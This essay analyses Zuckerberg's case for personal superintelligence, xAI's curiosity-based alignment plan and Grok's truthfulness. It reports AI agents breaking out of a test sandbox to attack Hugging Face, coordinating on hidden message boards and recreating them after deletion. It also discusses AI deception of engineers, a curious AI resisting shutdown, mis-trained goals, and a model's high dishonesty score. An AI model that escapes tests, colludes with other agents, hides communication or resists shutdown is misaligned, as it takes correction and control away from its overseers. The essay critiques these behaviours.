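A 40% chance that some attack succeeds may be acceptable if people can repair the damage, as they can with much cybercrime. A bank can refund stolen money, a company can restore its files from a backup, and engineers can fix the security flaw the thief used. Defenders also learn from each successful attack. People have put up with a steady level of online fraud for decades because the internet is worth the losses.

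Deaths from a pandemic can't be undone the way lost data can be restored from a backup. A single released germ could spread around the world before anyone had identified it, and a success rate that would be excellent for preventing bank fraud would be far too low for preventing pandemics. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg's essay never explains how his approach would handle a harm that society cannot learn from and fix afterwards.

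He does discuss biological weapons, pointing out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but few have, perhaps because it pays less than cybercrime. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "then we should adjust our strategy". He would rather control dangerous physical materials than knowledge, and he wants regulators to approve new treatments faster.

The physical controls are a good idea. An attacker needs materials and equipment however strong their AI is, and inspecting shipments may be easier than policing what people ask their agents. Faster treatments would help too. But governments could do both and still restrict the most dangerous AI capabilities, so neither is an argument for giving everyone access. Waiting for harmful examples is reasonable for a new kind of fraud, but with a pandemic the first example could kill millions of people.

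Few people have made such weapons, partly because making them takes rare skills. The superintelligent tutor that Zuckerberg promises everyone would make those skills much less rare, so the historical record is also less reassuring than it looks.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments should keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, much as they do with nuclear materials. Wang joined Meta a few months later to lead its superintelligence work. He and Zuckerberg may agree that companies should block the worst requests, but keeping some capabilities out of many people's hands doesn't fit easily with the claim that distributing superintelligence widely makes people safe.

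### An agent can be too loyal

Zuckerberg's claim that mass adoption would prove alignment is weak for reasons that apply to any popular product. But even if he is right and every agent faithfully serves its user, the 10 attackers in the calculation would have faithful agents too. Aligning each agent with its user makes a murderer's agent more dangerous, even as it makes other people's agents more useful to them.

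Meta would have to rely on its legal and safety limits to stop a user planning a murder. It can enforce those limits while the model runs on Meta's own computers, but if it releases the weights, people with some skill can retrain the model to ignore them. So although open weights give the strongest protection against a company that abuses its control, they make it hardest to stop a user who abuses the model.

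A billion agents may also be less varied than a billion people. If most of them run on the same few models, they could share a hidden fault, and an agent would have trouble noticing a fault it had itself. Zuckerberg writes that several leading developers with different values would strengthen the balance. By that reasoning, the world would be less safe if Meta's agent became as dominant as its social networks.

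In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) report that Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg about open source, because people need shared access to good AI to protect systems such as voting machines from hackers. But Lane thinks that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's AI, even if it were fully open, and he hopes for "as much competition as possible". His case for competition seems a better version of the balance-of-power argument than Zuckerberg's, since it doesn't depend on which company wins.

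### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 5 August 2026, five days before Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems during testing. It was the third case in a few weeks of an AI model improperly accessing an outside company, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had done similar things. In a statement carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said its model had exploited a weakness in an outside service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances".

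The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI's agents attacked it during a security test that was supposed to isolate them. According to Platformer, the agents had coordinated on secret message boards and made new ones when OpenAI found and deleted the originals. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 agents had communicated this way and about 700 had joined the attack.

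Both sides of the argument can cite these incidents. They fit Zuckerberg's warning about developers that keep powerful models to themselves, since these models caused trouble during testing inside the companies. He adds that Hugging Face used openly available models to repair its defences. This supports wide access, because a company under attack may not have time to ask a competitor for permission to use its best model.

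The developers had lost control of their own systems, and sharing those systems with more people would not have restored it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, asked what makes Meta think that "they — or anyone" could control something far more capable than people. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development and favours controllable tools instead. A pause would create problems of enforcement and concentrated power. Today's incidents show that control was unreliable in 2026, even for companies with expert staff and every reason to be careful, but they don't prove that control is impossible.

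The message boards are the evidence most relevant to Zuckerberg's argument, which expects agents with different goals to check one another. There, hundreds of supposedly separate agents cooperated against the people in charge of them. These agents all came from one company and were taking similar tests, so agents working for rival owners might behave differently. But a balance of power among people requires each agent to stay on its owner's side, and there may be no such balance if agents find it easier to cooperate with each other.

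Many people in the industry drew a more cautious conclusion than Zuckerberg. In July, over 1,100 people who work at leading AI companies put their names to a statement that asked Washington for a framework to slow and oversee AI development. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was one of them, according to Platformer.

### Equal access and equal power

In Zuckerberg's thought experiments, everybody has the same superintelligence, but under his plan everybody would have some and people who paid would have more. In the courtroom, the tenant might get one free agent for an hour while the landlord's law firm ran a thousand agents for a month. Current models usually do better when they have more computing power to think with, so the two sides would be unequal even if they used the same model.

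Meta plans to sell the extra computing power through what Zuckerberg calls a "dynamic auction mechanism". He says it will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". One advantage is that prices should fall when demand is low, so a student could run a long project cheaply overnight. Revenue from busy periods could also help pay for the free version.

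But an auction measures how much people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. Suppose a woman wants an agent to study her mother's rare disease and can afford to bid $30. A trading firm bids $300 for the same capacity because it expects to make $400. The firm wins, although most people would say the woman's question matters more. What people "collectively" choose through an auction therefore gives more weight to those with more money. Zuckerberg doesn't specify how much computing power the free version will include, and that amount would determine how much protection it gives people who are outbid.

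Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, is sympathetic to the goal. In *Manifesto Destiny* (2026), he welcomes Zuckerberg's challenge to the idea that a handful of people at a few laboratories should decide how AI spreads. He thinks open-weight models lower the barriers for newcomers, and that developers should build for ordinary people as well as large companies. But he notes that fewer than 3% of American households pay for AI tools, and that most users of free tools don't use them for the long, complicated tasks Zuckerberg envisions.

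Frazier also doubts whether Meta will follow through. In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on some of its policies, but it ended the votes a few years later. In his view, the Oversight Board, which it later set up to review its content decisions, has also largely fallen short. We can't learn much from these failures about whether wide access would be safe, but they are a reason not to let the plan depend on one company's promises.

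Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data do not cover every chip and are now a year old. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, a critic of Zuckerberg, finds it ironic that the head of one of these companies is campaigning for decentralization. In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (2026), Yank-Jacobs suggests that Zuckerberg's essay is either a cover for Meta's business interests or a sincere but confused statement of values.

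Owning computers is different from deciding what they do. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and Epoch AI estimated that those two companies and xAI together accounted for 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Zuckerberg could compare Meta to an electricity company, which owns power stations while its customers decide how to use the power. But governments generally regulate electricity companies' prices and require them to serve everyone, whereas Meta could change its prices or free allowance at any time. Downloading a model's weights is also of limited use to someone who can't afford a machine big enough to run it.

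Meta's choices since August have not helped its case. In *Meta* (2026), The Week's round-up of reactions, Dave Lee of Bloomberg argued that Meta lacked an all-powerful closed model only because it had failed to build a competitive one. Meta may have had good safety reasons for keeping Muse Wonder Full closed in October, but keeping it closed is also what one would expect if Lee was right.

People also have some power over institutions that depend on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. A government that wants an army, for example, has to keep its soldiers reasonably content. As AI replaces human workers, institutions may have less reason to care what people want, even if no AI rebels and no dictator seizes power.

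A personal agent could help someone complain to a company, compare politicians or organise a protest, but it could not make the company need her labour again. Zuckerberg would presumably reply that people will remain useful, because he expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. If so, his case for safety depends on that forecast, and an error in it would leave people with fewer jobs and less power to protect themselves.

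### A machine that outweighs everyone

Zuckerberg himself raises one of the most serious objections to his argument. He accepts that AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves with little human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He writes that any laboratory that didn't give such a system plenty of computing power would fall behind. But he adds that a hundredfold gain in efficiency could give the system more power than everyone else combined and make it "the singular superintelligence we fear".

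Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and a self-improving system has one of them. If the system becomes 100 times as efficient, it can do as much as 100 ordinary units, while everyone else has 99. Spreading those 99 units evenly among eight billion people would not change their total.

Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta and other companies to build a great deal of computing capacity and commit the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. He thinks the rest would be enough to stay competitive in self-improvement. This may slow the danger down, but having most of the computing capacity might not give people most of the intelligence. If a company reserved 80 units of capacity for people and gave 20 to a self-improving system that became 100 times as efficient, the system would have the equivalent of 2,000 units, compared with people's 80.

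The remedy could still work if the company quickly passed every improvement on to people's agents. Everyone's share would become 100 times as powerful, and the ratio would go back to 80 to 20. But the company would have to share its most valuable discoveries, and the system would have to reveal them. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message boards after OpenAI deleted them, so it would be unwise to assume that a much more capable system would reveal everything it had learned.

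It is also unclear what would count as serving people's goals. Meta uses large amounts of computing power to choose advertisements, which it could describe as helping people find products they want. Without a published definition and an outside auditor, nobody could tell whether a company had kept the majority of its computing power for people's goals.

Zuckerberg also mentions the possibility that several laboratories build self-improving AI at about the same time and their systems check one another. He rightly doubts that people could count on those systems to be benevolent. Two very powerful systems might restrain each other, but they might also make a deal that left people out, or fight a war in which people were the main casualties. He wants laboratories to watch their self-improving systems carefully and to "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if they notice harmful behaviour. So in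 the hardest case, he too relies on companies to control their AI and cooperate with one another.

### Should the companies slow down together?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a three-step safety plan that included a coordinated slowdown by companies and countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI* (2026).

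He wrote on X that every laboratory has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at whatever pace it needs to train its models safely. He argued that companies face large legal liabilities if their models cause harm, and that Meta had already delayed Muse by several months to make it safer. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he said. He repeated that companies should commit most of their computing power to serving people rather than racing towards self-improvement.

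It is reasonable to be wary of a coordinated slowdown. The companies that set its terms could use them to keep newcomers out, and a country that cheated might gain an advantage. Meta's delay also shows that one company can wait without the others' agreement, and Muse still attracted millions of users.

But the incentives Zuckerberg describes mostly protect customers. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as saying that people won't want agents that are "misaligned with them and that don't do what they ask". That gives Meta a reason to stop Muse from booking the wrong hotel, but less reason to protect strangers whom a user wants to harm, since those strangers don't choose the product. Liability helps to fill this gap, but only up to the amount a company can pay. It could cover a data breach, but a pandemic could cost far more than any company owns.

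Zuckerberg's position in September is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote in August. In Meta's essay, he called AI perhaps the most competitive industry in history and said that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He warned that delaying American models by a month could add significant risk to American leadership, and that laboratories that held back from self-improvement would inevitably fall behind. If so, a company that slows down alone puts itself at a serious disadvantage, which is the main reason for companies to slow down together. Delaying an assistant by a few months is also much easier than giving up a lead in self-improvement.

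Yank-Jacobs thinks Meta now has enough influence to make this race worse. Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which customers come to expect high safety standards and competitors have to match them. He argues that if Meta gains ground by moving faster with fewer safeguards, more careful companies will feel pressure to lower their standards. This would have been a minor concern in 2025, because Meta's models were well behind, but it has become a much bigger one since Muse Wonder came out.

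Zuckerberg has also directly influenced government policy. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that in May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI safety after phone calls from Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks, a former Trump adviser. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that Zuckerberg pitched a voluntary agreement at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, in late September and then drafted it.

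On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority, and take steps to stop models from hacking into other systems. The commitment also calls for outside evaluation and for an independent committee of each company's board to review progress.

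These are useful measures, and the one on hacking is a direct response to the summer's break-ins. But the White House did not announce any way to enforce them. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start".

Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump also said the companies are "going to be policing each other". This is Zuckerberg's balance of power with six companies instead of billions of people. The companies may well watch one another closely, since each would like to expose its rivals' mistakes. But a company can't easily see what happens inside a rival's laboratory, and the agreement gives it no penalty to impose if it discovers a broken promise.

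## xAI's mission to understand the universe

Mark Zuckerberg wants each person to direct a superintelligence, but Elon Musk doubts that people will be able to direct one. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if machine intelligence were a million times greater than biological intelligence, it would be "foolish" to expect people to stay in control of it. He hopes instead that giving AI xAI's mission, to understand the universe, as its goal will lead it to treat people well even though they are not in charge.

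### Who does the understanding?

Musk described the project in April 2023, before xAI launched. He said he would start "TruthGPT", an AI that "tries to understand the nature of the universe", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. He thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe people out "because we are an interesting part of the universe". He was describing an AI that seeks understanding itself and studies people as part of the universe.

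Musk kept that idea when he launched xAI in July 2023. In *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, McBride and Metz (2023) quoted him as wanting to build "a good AGI" whose overarching purpose was "just trying to understand the universe". Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press traced the launch back to the April interview, but paraphrased Musk as saying that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. Understanding humanity is a friendlier aim than Musk's aim of understanding the universe, of which humanity is a very small part.

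By May 2024, xAI's stated mission had become to help people understand the universe. DW's *AI Lexicon — X* (2024) quoted the company's website, which promised to "accelerate human scientific discovery" and to advance "our collective understanding of the universe". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share prospectus, described Musk's mission as "to enable humanity to understand the universe". SpaceXAI's Memphis page, *Understand the Universe*, says the company builds AI "specifically to advance human comprehension and capabilities".

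If a future version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, worked out what dark matter is but no physicist could follow the explanation, xAI would have succeeded by the 2023 wording of its mission but not by the 2024 wording, which requires people to understand the universe better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws the same distinction in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and points out that only a mission about human understanding requires humans to exist.

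The slogan on SpaceXAI's careers page, *Build AI that advances humanity*, goes furthest towards making people the purpose of the work, though it doesn't specify what advancing humanity would involve. So the company's written wording has become more focused on people since 2023. Musk still uses the older version when he explains in interviews why the mission makes AI safe. He has to, because his safety argument depends on the AI itself being curious, and a tool that helps physicists doesn't need to be.

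### Why a curious AI might keep people

Musk reasons that an AI that wants to understand the universe will be curious about everything in it and will prefer interesting things to dull ones. He thinks humanity is more interesting than whatever would be left without it, so he concludes that the AI will preserve humanity and will probably want to see it grow. He often compares Earth with Mars. He loves Mars, but he told Patel it is "kind of boring because it's got a bunch of rocks".

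One attraction of this plan is that it seems to avoid choosing a morality for everyone. Musk said in July 2023 that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to ask "whose morality", and that an AI taught to be good might flip into its opposite. Scott Alexander, who writes about AI and psychiatry, quotes these arguments in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He thinks the plan would fail, but he is also uncomfortable with building one culture's values into a superintelligence. He sees little evidence that a good AI would flip, and adds that if it could, a curious AI could flip too and come to prefer moon rocks to people.

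Musk's best point is that keeping people would take very few of a superintelligence's resources. When Patel asked why an AI would not rather have more robots, Musk answered that getting rid of humanity would free up resources for only "a very small number" of them, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned by watching what people did next. Physics supports his point about resources, because Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that could use the rest of the solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone.

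But humanity is easily more interesting than rocks and identical robots. Patel suggested that the AI could build "a million different varieties of robots", and Musk did not explain why people would be more interesting than those. Alexander imagines an AI that has studied human flourishing for a thousand years and starts to find the idea of intelligent lizard-people more appealing. Musk could reply that the AI has room for both and could put the lizard-people on another planet. That may be right, but the argument then depends on people needing few resources, rather than on their being the most interesting thing available.

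An AI could also preserve information about people without keeping them alive, much as a library can scan a book and throw away the paper. Alexander suggests that a curious AI might take a few thousand people apart to learn how they work, then run simulations of the rest. A careful scientist would worry that a simulation might miss something real people would have done. But a superintelligence might not worry enough about this to leave eight billion people undisturbed.

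### Interesting is not the same as well treated

Even an AI that kept people alive might not treat them well. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. An AI that wanted to understand happiness might let half the world flourish and make the other half miserable as a control group. Curiosity can also end once it is satisfied. Alexander writes that scientists have sometimes kept colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to experiments that were much worse for the rats once they found out.

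Much of what historians find interesting was terrible to live through. Musk's own theory about simulations illustrates this. He told Patel that if people are living in a simulation, whoever runs it probably shuts down dull simulations, so interesting outcomes are more likely. If he is right, beings who value interesting outcomes were already in charge of humanity during the two world wars and allowed them to happen.

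Musk has answered the worry about how AI would treat people mainly by pointing to how people treat chimpanzees. Patel pointed out that people are trying to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to set up protected areas for them. He returned to the comparison in an October interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson. According to a translation by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expects a superintelligence to watch people from a distance and to value human civilisation as a sample of how evolution can turn out.

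The chimpanzees are a reasonable example of survival, but a poor one of what curiosity does. For decades, curious scientists deliberately infected chimpanzees with hepatitis to study the disease. Most of that work ended because people were troubled by what it did to the animals and had found other methods. Scientists were still interested in hepatitis. Even in a well-run reserve, people decide where the chimpanzees can live.

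When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best that people could hope for, Musk said that an AI with the right values would want human civilisation to expand. He said he would tell Grok, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness." That instruction may be sensible, but Grok wouldn't need it if curiosity alone led to human expansion. By adding goals beyond curiosity, Musk is still choosing values for the AI.

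He has since suggested that AI could instead aim to maximise the total freedom of action of all human beings. He made the suggestion on 1 December 2026, in a Tablet magazine podcast interview that Huxiu also translated. This goal handles Alexander's worst cases better than curiosity does, because a person in a laboratory tank has hardly any freedom. It also makes people the purpose again. But one person's freedom often limits another's, as when a factory owner wants to empty waste into a river where other people swim. An AI that adds up everyone's freedom has to decide how much each kind is worth, which brings back the question of whose morality it should use.

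### Getting the goal into the machine

All of this assumes that a developer can make an AI curious in the intended way. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence could devote itself to curing diseases or to counting grains of sand. The thesis allows for a curious AI that is fond of people, but it implies that greater intelligence alone would not produce one, so developers would have to create that goal on purpose.

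Musk seems to accept this, since he says only that developers can "try to have the right values". Patel pressed him with the example of physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, who made real discoveries while working for murderous governments. Musk answered that scientists who are stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. That is true of some of them, but it rather supports Patel's point, because their honesty about physics did not stop them from building weapons for those governments.

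Alexander explains why training might not give an AI the goal its developers intended. Developers reward an AI for what it does, and several different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. An AI rewarded for curiosity might explore Mayan ruins, send probes to Neptune and pass every test, but its actual goal might be certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that goal by destroying the solar system, since there is nothing left to find out about empty space. An AI that had learned to like complexity might replace people with random noise, which is more complex than people by some mathematical definitions.

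Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, make a similar objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on their book's website. They write that training an AI to seek the truth is not a way to make it care about truth, and they cite Grok's antisemitic outbursts as an early sign of how little control developers have. They add that an AI that did care about truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. An AI with moderate curiosity and several other aims might well leave people alone, but Musk's plan in 2023 was for a "maximally curious" AI, which is the kind they have in mind.

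Musk replied that in training, "reality is the best verifier". He argued that a badly designed rocket blows up, so developers can reward an AI for designs that work and the AI cannot cheat. Patel objected that an AI could design an engine that works perfectly and still lie to the engineers about what else it does. Musk answered that people already deceive one another constantly. This is true, but it doesn't reduce the problem.

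Musk was more convincing about tools for looking inside an AI and tracing where a mistaken or deceptive thought began. He praised Anthropic's work on these tools and said that xAI was building its own. Good tools would make many plans safer, so they are a reason for some optimism about AI in general, but not for preferring curiosity as the goal. Musk claims only that trying is better than not trying: "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties."

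xAI's plan to make AI curious may be hard to reverse if it goes wrong. Alexander points out that someone with an obedient AI can order it to be curious, then order it to stop if it starts experimenting on people, but someone who makes an AI curious from the beginning can't rely on it to obey. Musk told Patel that to understand the universe "you have to be curious and you have to exist", which would also give a curious AI a good reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

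Obedience has dangers too, since an obedient AI is only as good as the person giving the orders. Alexander credits Musk with not trying to be that person. But whoever picks an AI's permanent goal also decides for everyone else, and can't use what they learn from the result to correct the choice.

### A mission inside a rocket company

Musk's xAI acquired his social network X in March 2025, and his company SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted his announcement that the combined company would be "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe", by which he meant a vast amount of solar-powered AI in space.

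The company's name has changed more than its mission, and an outsider can't tell from any of the names whom the AI will serve. Musk told Patel that month that X was "a largely irony-proof name", because nobody could turn it into its opposite as he had just done with OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that he agreed to the change in October, in reply to a user on X who had asked about the idea, and gave no date for it.

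In its prospectus, filed on 1 June, SpaceX adds xAI's mission of understanding the universe's "true nature" to its older aim of spreading life to other planets. It also wants to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". The aims are meant to support one another. SpaceX's rockets would carry solar-powered computers into orbit from as early as 2028, and the AI running on them would speed up science and exploration.

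In the first quarter of 2026, AI accounted for $7.7 billion of SpaceX's capital spending of about $10.1 billion. The AI business brought in $818 million in revenue and made an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion, while the division that includes Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, made an operating profit of about $1.2 billion. Starlink's customers are therefore helping to fund xAI's attempt to understand the universe, much as Meta's advertisers help to fund its work on personal superintelligence.

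The prospectus also contains the recent xAI wording that is closest to OpenAI's old promise. SpaceX says its goal is for AI to become "a force for human flourishing and a benefit to civilization", and it hopes to improve "the daily lives of all humans". Living people therefore have a place in the mission, but these phrases come from the explanation of why SpaceX needs solar power in space. The mission statement itself mentions life and consciousness but not humans.

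### Consciousness, civilisation and people alive today

The choice of the word "consciousness" matters more because it might include AI as well as humans and other animals. Musk expects nearly all future intelligence to be artificial, and he told Patel that "the important thing is consciousness", though he conceded that AI consciousness is debatable. Patel then asked whether SpaceX's mission was for AI on Mars to carry on even if something happened to the humans. Musk said yes, but added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted to make sure people were at least "along for the ride".

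Whether a galaxy full of brilliant machines with no people in it would meet Musk's standard therefore depends on whether AI systems can be conscious, which nobody knows. It would be a complete failure if they can't, because nobody would be there to experience anything, but it might count as a success if they can. If the mission were to preserve human consciousness, that galaxy would be a failure in either case.

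Musk does often include the word "human". Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports that he told The Economist in July that his real mission had always been to preserve human consciousness far into the future, with Mars as a means of doing so and AI as a necessary part of any plan. Huxiu reported that in December he suggested people might turn out to be only the start-up program for digital superintelligence, but he still sided with humans and said that superintelligence would ideally look after people.

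Mowshowitz thinks Musk is "pro-human in theory" but in practice is preparing for a future without people. Mowshowitz stops short of calling him a successionist, someone content for AI to replace humanity, because Musk would still prefer people to survive. This seems a fair reading of the February interview, in which Musk treated human survival as something he would like to add to a future that was already good, but it fits the December interview less well. Musk's preference for people is probably sincere, but he has not shown that an AI with xAI's mission would share it.

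"Civilisation" raises a different problem, because a civilisation can survive even if most of its people die. Suppose SpaceX builds a self-sufficient city of a million people on Mars, and an asteroid then destroys life on Earth. Civilisation would survive, but the city would have protected only about one person in 8,000. It would still be worth having, because without it nobody would survive and there would be no future generations.

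These aims usually do not conflict, because better medicines and cheap internet access would help people now and strengthen civilisation later. The aims do conflict over risk. Someone who cares mainly about consciousness lasting for millions of years might accept a dangerous AI project that could help it spread, while someone with a family and forty years left to live might want much longer to check that the project is safe.

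### What holds xAI to its mission

For about a year, xAI had a legal duty beyond making money. Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, incorporated it in Nevada in March 2023, Metz and McBride reported. According to Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, it was a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose founding documents commit it to a public purpose. The Decoder reports that this purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", and that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its effect on the public.

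xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays an investigation by CNBC. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, having accused it of abandoning its own founding mission. That same month, xAI's website was still promising to advance "our collective understanding of the universe".

The loss of benefit corporation status mattered, but its importance is easy to exaggerate. Benefit corporation laws generally let only a company's shareholders and directors enforce them, so a member of the public who thought xAI was harming society could not have sued it on those grounds. "Positive impact" is also vague enough to cover most businesses. The yearly report was probably the more useful part, because outsiders could have checked it against the company's conduct.

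Since the merger, xAI has belonged to SpaceX, a Texas corporation that Musk controls. Shares sold to the public carry one vote each, and Musk's Class B shares carry ten. Fortune (2026) noted that Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board, regardless of how everyone else votes. The news digest 1440 put Musk's share of the votes at roughly 85%. The prospectus warns investors that he will be able to decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval, and that SpaceX will use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules.

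Musk told The Economist that he took SpaceX public partly so that the public could own a piece of it. Its new shareholders can profit from it, but they can't outvote him if he changes the mission or loses interest in it. Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta, though he has proposed that independent directors review model releases. An owner with this much control can also protect a mission from investors who only want quick returns, and Musk has stuck with Mars for more than twenty years. How reassuring this is depends on how much people trust his judgment about what is good for humanity.

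### Building first what nobody can control

In August 2026 Musk told staff at Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that SpaceX had to build AI before other companies did. His reason was that AI will inevitably become too advanced for people to control. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, citing a report by The Information, argued that this reasoning makes no sense and asked why it matters who builds the technology first if nobody can control it.

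Parents can't control their adult children, but they have a lot of influence over what kind of adults they become. Musk made roughly this case to Isaacson in October, according to Huxiu. He said that no one person can stop the worldwide AI race, so the choice is between watching it and taking part, and those who take part may be able to correct the models' course. If an AI's values will still matter after people lose control of it, it is reasonable to care who chooses those values.

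However, this is mainly a reason to build AI well. Being first helps only if xAI's system has better values than its rivals' systems and its head start lets it restrain them. The result would be a single, enormously powerful AI under nobody's control, with a goal that one company had selected. That is very close to what Zuckerberg says he fears most. It is also hard to reconcile with the view of Kyle Kosic, one of xAI's first employees, who said in the company's early days that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities", as McBride and Metz reported.

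Racing also leaves less time to make sure the values are right. In February, Mowshowitz wrote that xAI's former safety team had left, and that Musk had responded by dismissing such teams as powerless and saying that safety was everyone's job at xAI. Making everyone responsible can work if any engineer can stop a launch, but it can also mean that nobody has the time or authority to do so.

Musk has also given different answers on whether anyone can slow the AI race. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he signed the call for a six-month pause. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, criticised him for seeking a pause while speeding up his own work. In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that trying to stop or slow superintelligence was pointless, but two months later he backed Dario Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown. In 2023 he said that he would like everyone to slow down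 but expected that they would not, which would reconcile these positions. As the head of a leading AI company, however, he has some influence over whether they do.

Musk had earlier helped to found OpenAI, which is now one of xAI's rivals. In the December interview, he recalled that he had wanted a counterweight to Google after its co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side against machines. He wanted OpenAI to be an open, nonprofit organisation that cared about the human future.

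## What truth-seeking requires, and how Grok measures up

People can check the answers Grok gives today, but they can't yet check whether a superintelligence that wants to understand the universe would treat them well. When xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). xAI uses "truth-seeking" to mean aiming at what is true even when the answer is unpopular. That takes at least five qualities, and a chatbot can have some without the others.

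### Five qualities that can come apart

| Quality | What it requires | An AI that has it but lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its statements are true | It gets nine quiz questions in ten right but sounds certain about all ten, so it is badly calibrated |
| Calibration | It is right as often as its confidence implies | It says it is 60% sure of each answer and is right 60% of the time, so it is often inaccurate |
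| Honesty | It says only what it holds to be true | It sincerely names a capital city that the country replaced years ago, so it is inaccurate |
| Even-handedness | It treats people with opposing values fairly | It writes equally good essays for and against a wealth tax but makes up the statistics in both, so it is dishonest |
| Independence | Its owner's opinions do not sway its answers | It ignores its owner but takes all its politics from one newspaper, so it is not even-handed |

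*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system truthful if the things it states are true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A drug company could train a sales chatbot to believe that its pills have no side effects. The chatbot would be honest when it told patients so, but they would still be misinformed. Evans and his colleagues call this "strategic delusion", and it is one reason they prefer to judge AI systems by whether their statements are true. Another is that people can check a statement against the world, but it is hard to find out what a machine believes, or whether it believes anything.

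No system is right every time, so "Truthful AI" proposes blaming an AI only for "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements it should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. The paper also points out that a system that says nothing is perfectly truthful. A useful truth-seeker therefore has to answer questions as well as avoid mistakes.

xAI's own tests look mainly at honesty. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". It measures this with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie, to see whether it still reports what it believes.

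One Grok model did badly on this test. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, xAI published a safety framework that set a limit of 50% on dishonest answers, and the following week it announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result did not raise serious concerns because people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant. A coding model is less likely to mislead the public about politics or medicine, but a programmer also needs to know whether the model really ran the tests it claims to have run.

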